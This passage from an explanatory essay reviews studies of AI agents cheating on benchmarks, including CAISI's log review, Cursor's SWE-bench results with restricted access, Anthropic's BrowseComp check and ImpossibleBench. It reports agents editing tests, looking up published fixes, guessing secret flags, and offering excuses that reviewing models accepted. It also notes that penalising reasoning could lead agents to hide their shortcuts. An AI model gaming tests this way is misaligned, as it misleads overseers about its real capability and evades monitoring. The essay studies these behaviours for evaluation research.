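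On those larger tasks, it was more effective to tell agents that they could end the job by submitting a short request for human help if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a relatively small loss on honest tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

These agents had the same information as before and could still edit the tests, but they were now allowed to finish by admitting the problem. In contrast, OpenAI's strict answer formats gave GPT-5.2 no acceptable way to say that an image was missing. An agent's response to an obstacle therefore depends heavily on what else its instructions allow.

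How often an agent switches to another tool also depends on the reason it receives when a tool call fails. In the baseline condition of *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), all nine low-cost models switched less often after an explicit denial than after a technical fault, with differences of 9 to 50 percentage points.

### When the answers are within reach

Many tests of AI agents use old software bugs or past hacking competitions, whose solutions are often on the web. The tests work as intended only if the agent doesn't find those solutions. Removing the solutions from the agent's training data would not prevent this form of leakage, because the agent can find them while it works.

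CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its own past evaluations for such cases, and people checked every case of successful cheating. It published the results in November 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published solution during three of its attempts and o3 during one, and no other model did. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice found a later version of the software that contained the fix. On five other tasks, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, passed the tests with code that did not properly fix the bug.

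CAISI reports that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Each Cybench challenge asks for a secret piece of text, and all 14 models in that part of the review tried at least once to guess it without solving the challenge. These agents often made up an answer when they lacked one, but no guess was right. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases and that it ran different models on different tests, so the counts don't give a fair ranking of the models.

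Newer agents look up answers far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the AI code editor company Cursor, Jain examined Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. An AI reviewer read 731 of the model's attempts and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of the successful ones. Jain's team then removed the projects' histories and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

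The fall in Opus 4.8's score is much smaller than the share of fixes it had looked up. Retrieved fixes accounted for about

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points

of its original score, and it lost 14. If the whole loss came from those tasks, the model could still solve about three-quarters of them without the published fix. It had mostly looked up answers that it could have worked out. The estimate is rough, since the AI reviewer may have misjudged some attempts and the restrictions also blocked ordinary online documentation, which an honest programmer would use.

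Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a similar result. Anthropic tested a group of agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and an improved check flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

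Access to published fixes can also distort comparisons between models. The next table gives Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, as the percentage of tasks solved. Each model ran at its highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
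| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

With open access, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points. With restricted access it leads by 6, so about 9 points of the apparent improvement depended on access that the restrictions removed. The GPT models show no such growth from one version to the next. Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but its own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the results more credible.

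Restricting access lowered every score in the table. Jain does not report how often agents looked for other routes once the usual ones were closed. If they did, they did not find enough to make up for the loss. Jain's team also saw more attempts to find the answers when they told the model to work without stopping, another sign that instructions affect its behavior.

In one of Jain's cases, the agent did resort to a workaround because the bug it was asked to fix was missing from the test environment. The bug was reported in 2019, but the environment contained a later version of the software, in which it no longer occurred. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, and inferred that someone had already fixed it. It then searched for the fix instead of writing one. Jain adds that stronger models can sometimes infer that they are being tested, particularly when the task comes from an old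 public project.

This is close to the fear that a model will notice a gap and work around it. But the agent had a task, a way to investigate, and a published answer to find, none of which a model has in pretraining. The agent noticed that the bug was missing only because its task required it to look for one, and nobody had hidden the bug to restrict the agent.

### Checking an agent's work

Developers can also check an agent's work for shortcuts instead of restricting its access to information. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review records of successful cheating, the models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases on the short LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified breaking the instructions as a way to keep the software compatible with older versions, and the reviewer accepted the excuse.

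Penalising an agent for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning could make such checks harder. The penalty would not withhold any information, so the agent could still take the same shortcuts. It could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by not mentioning it. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, took away something the agents needed to cheat.
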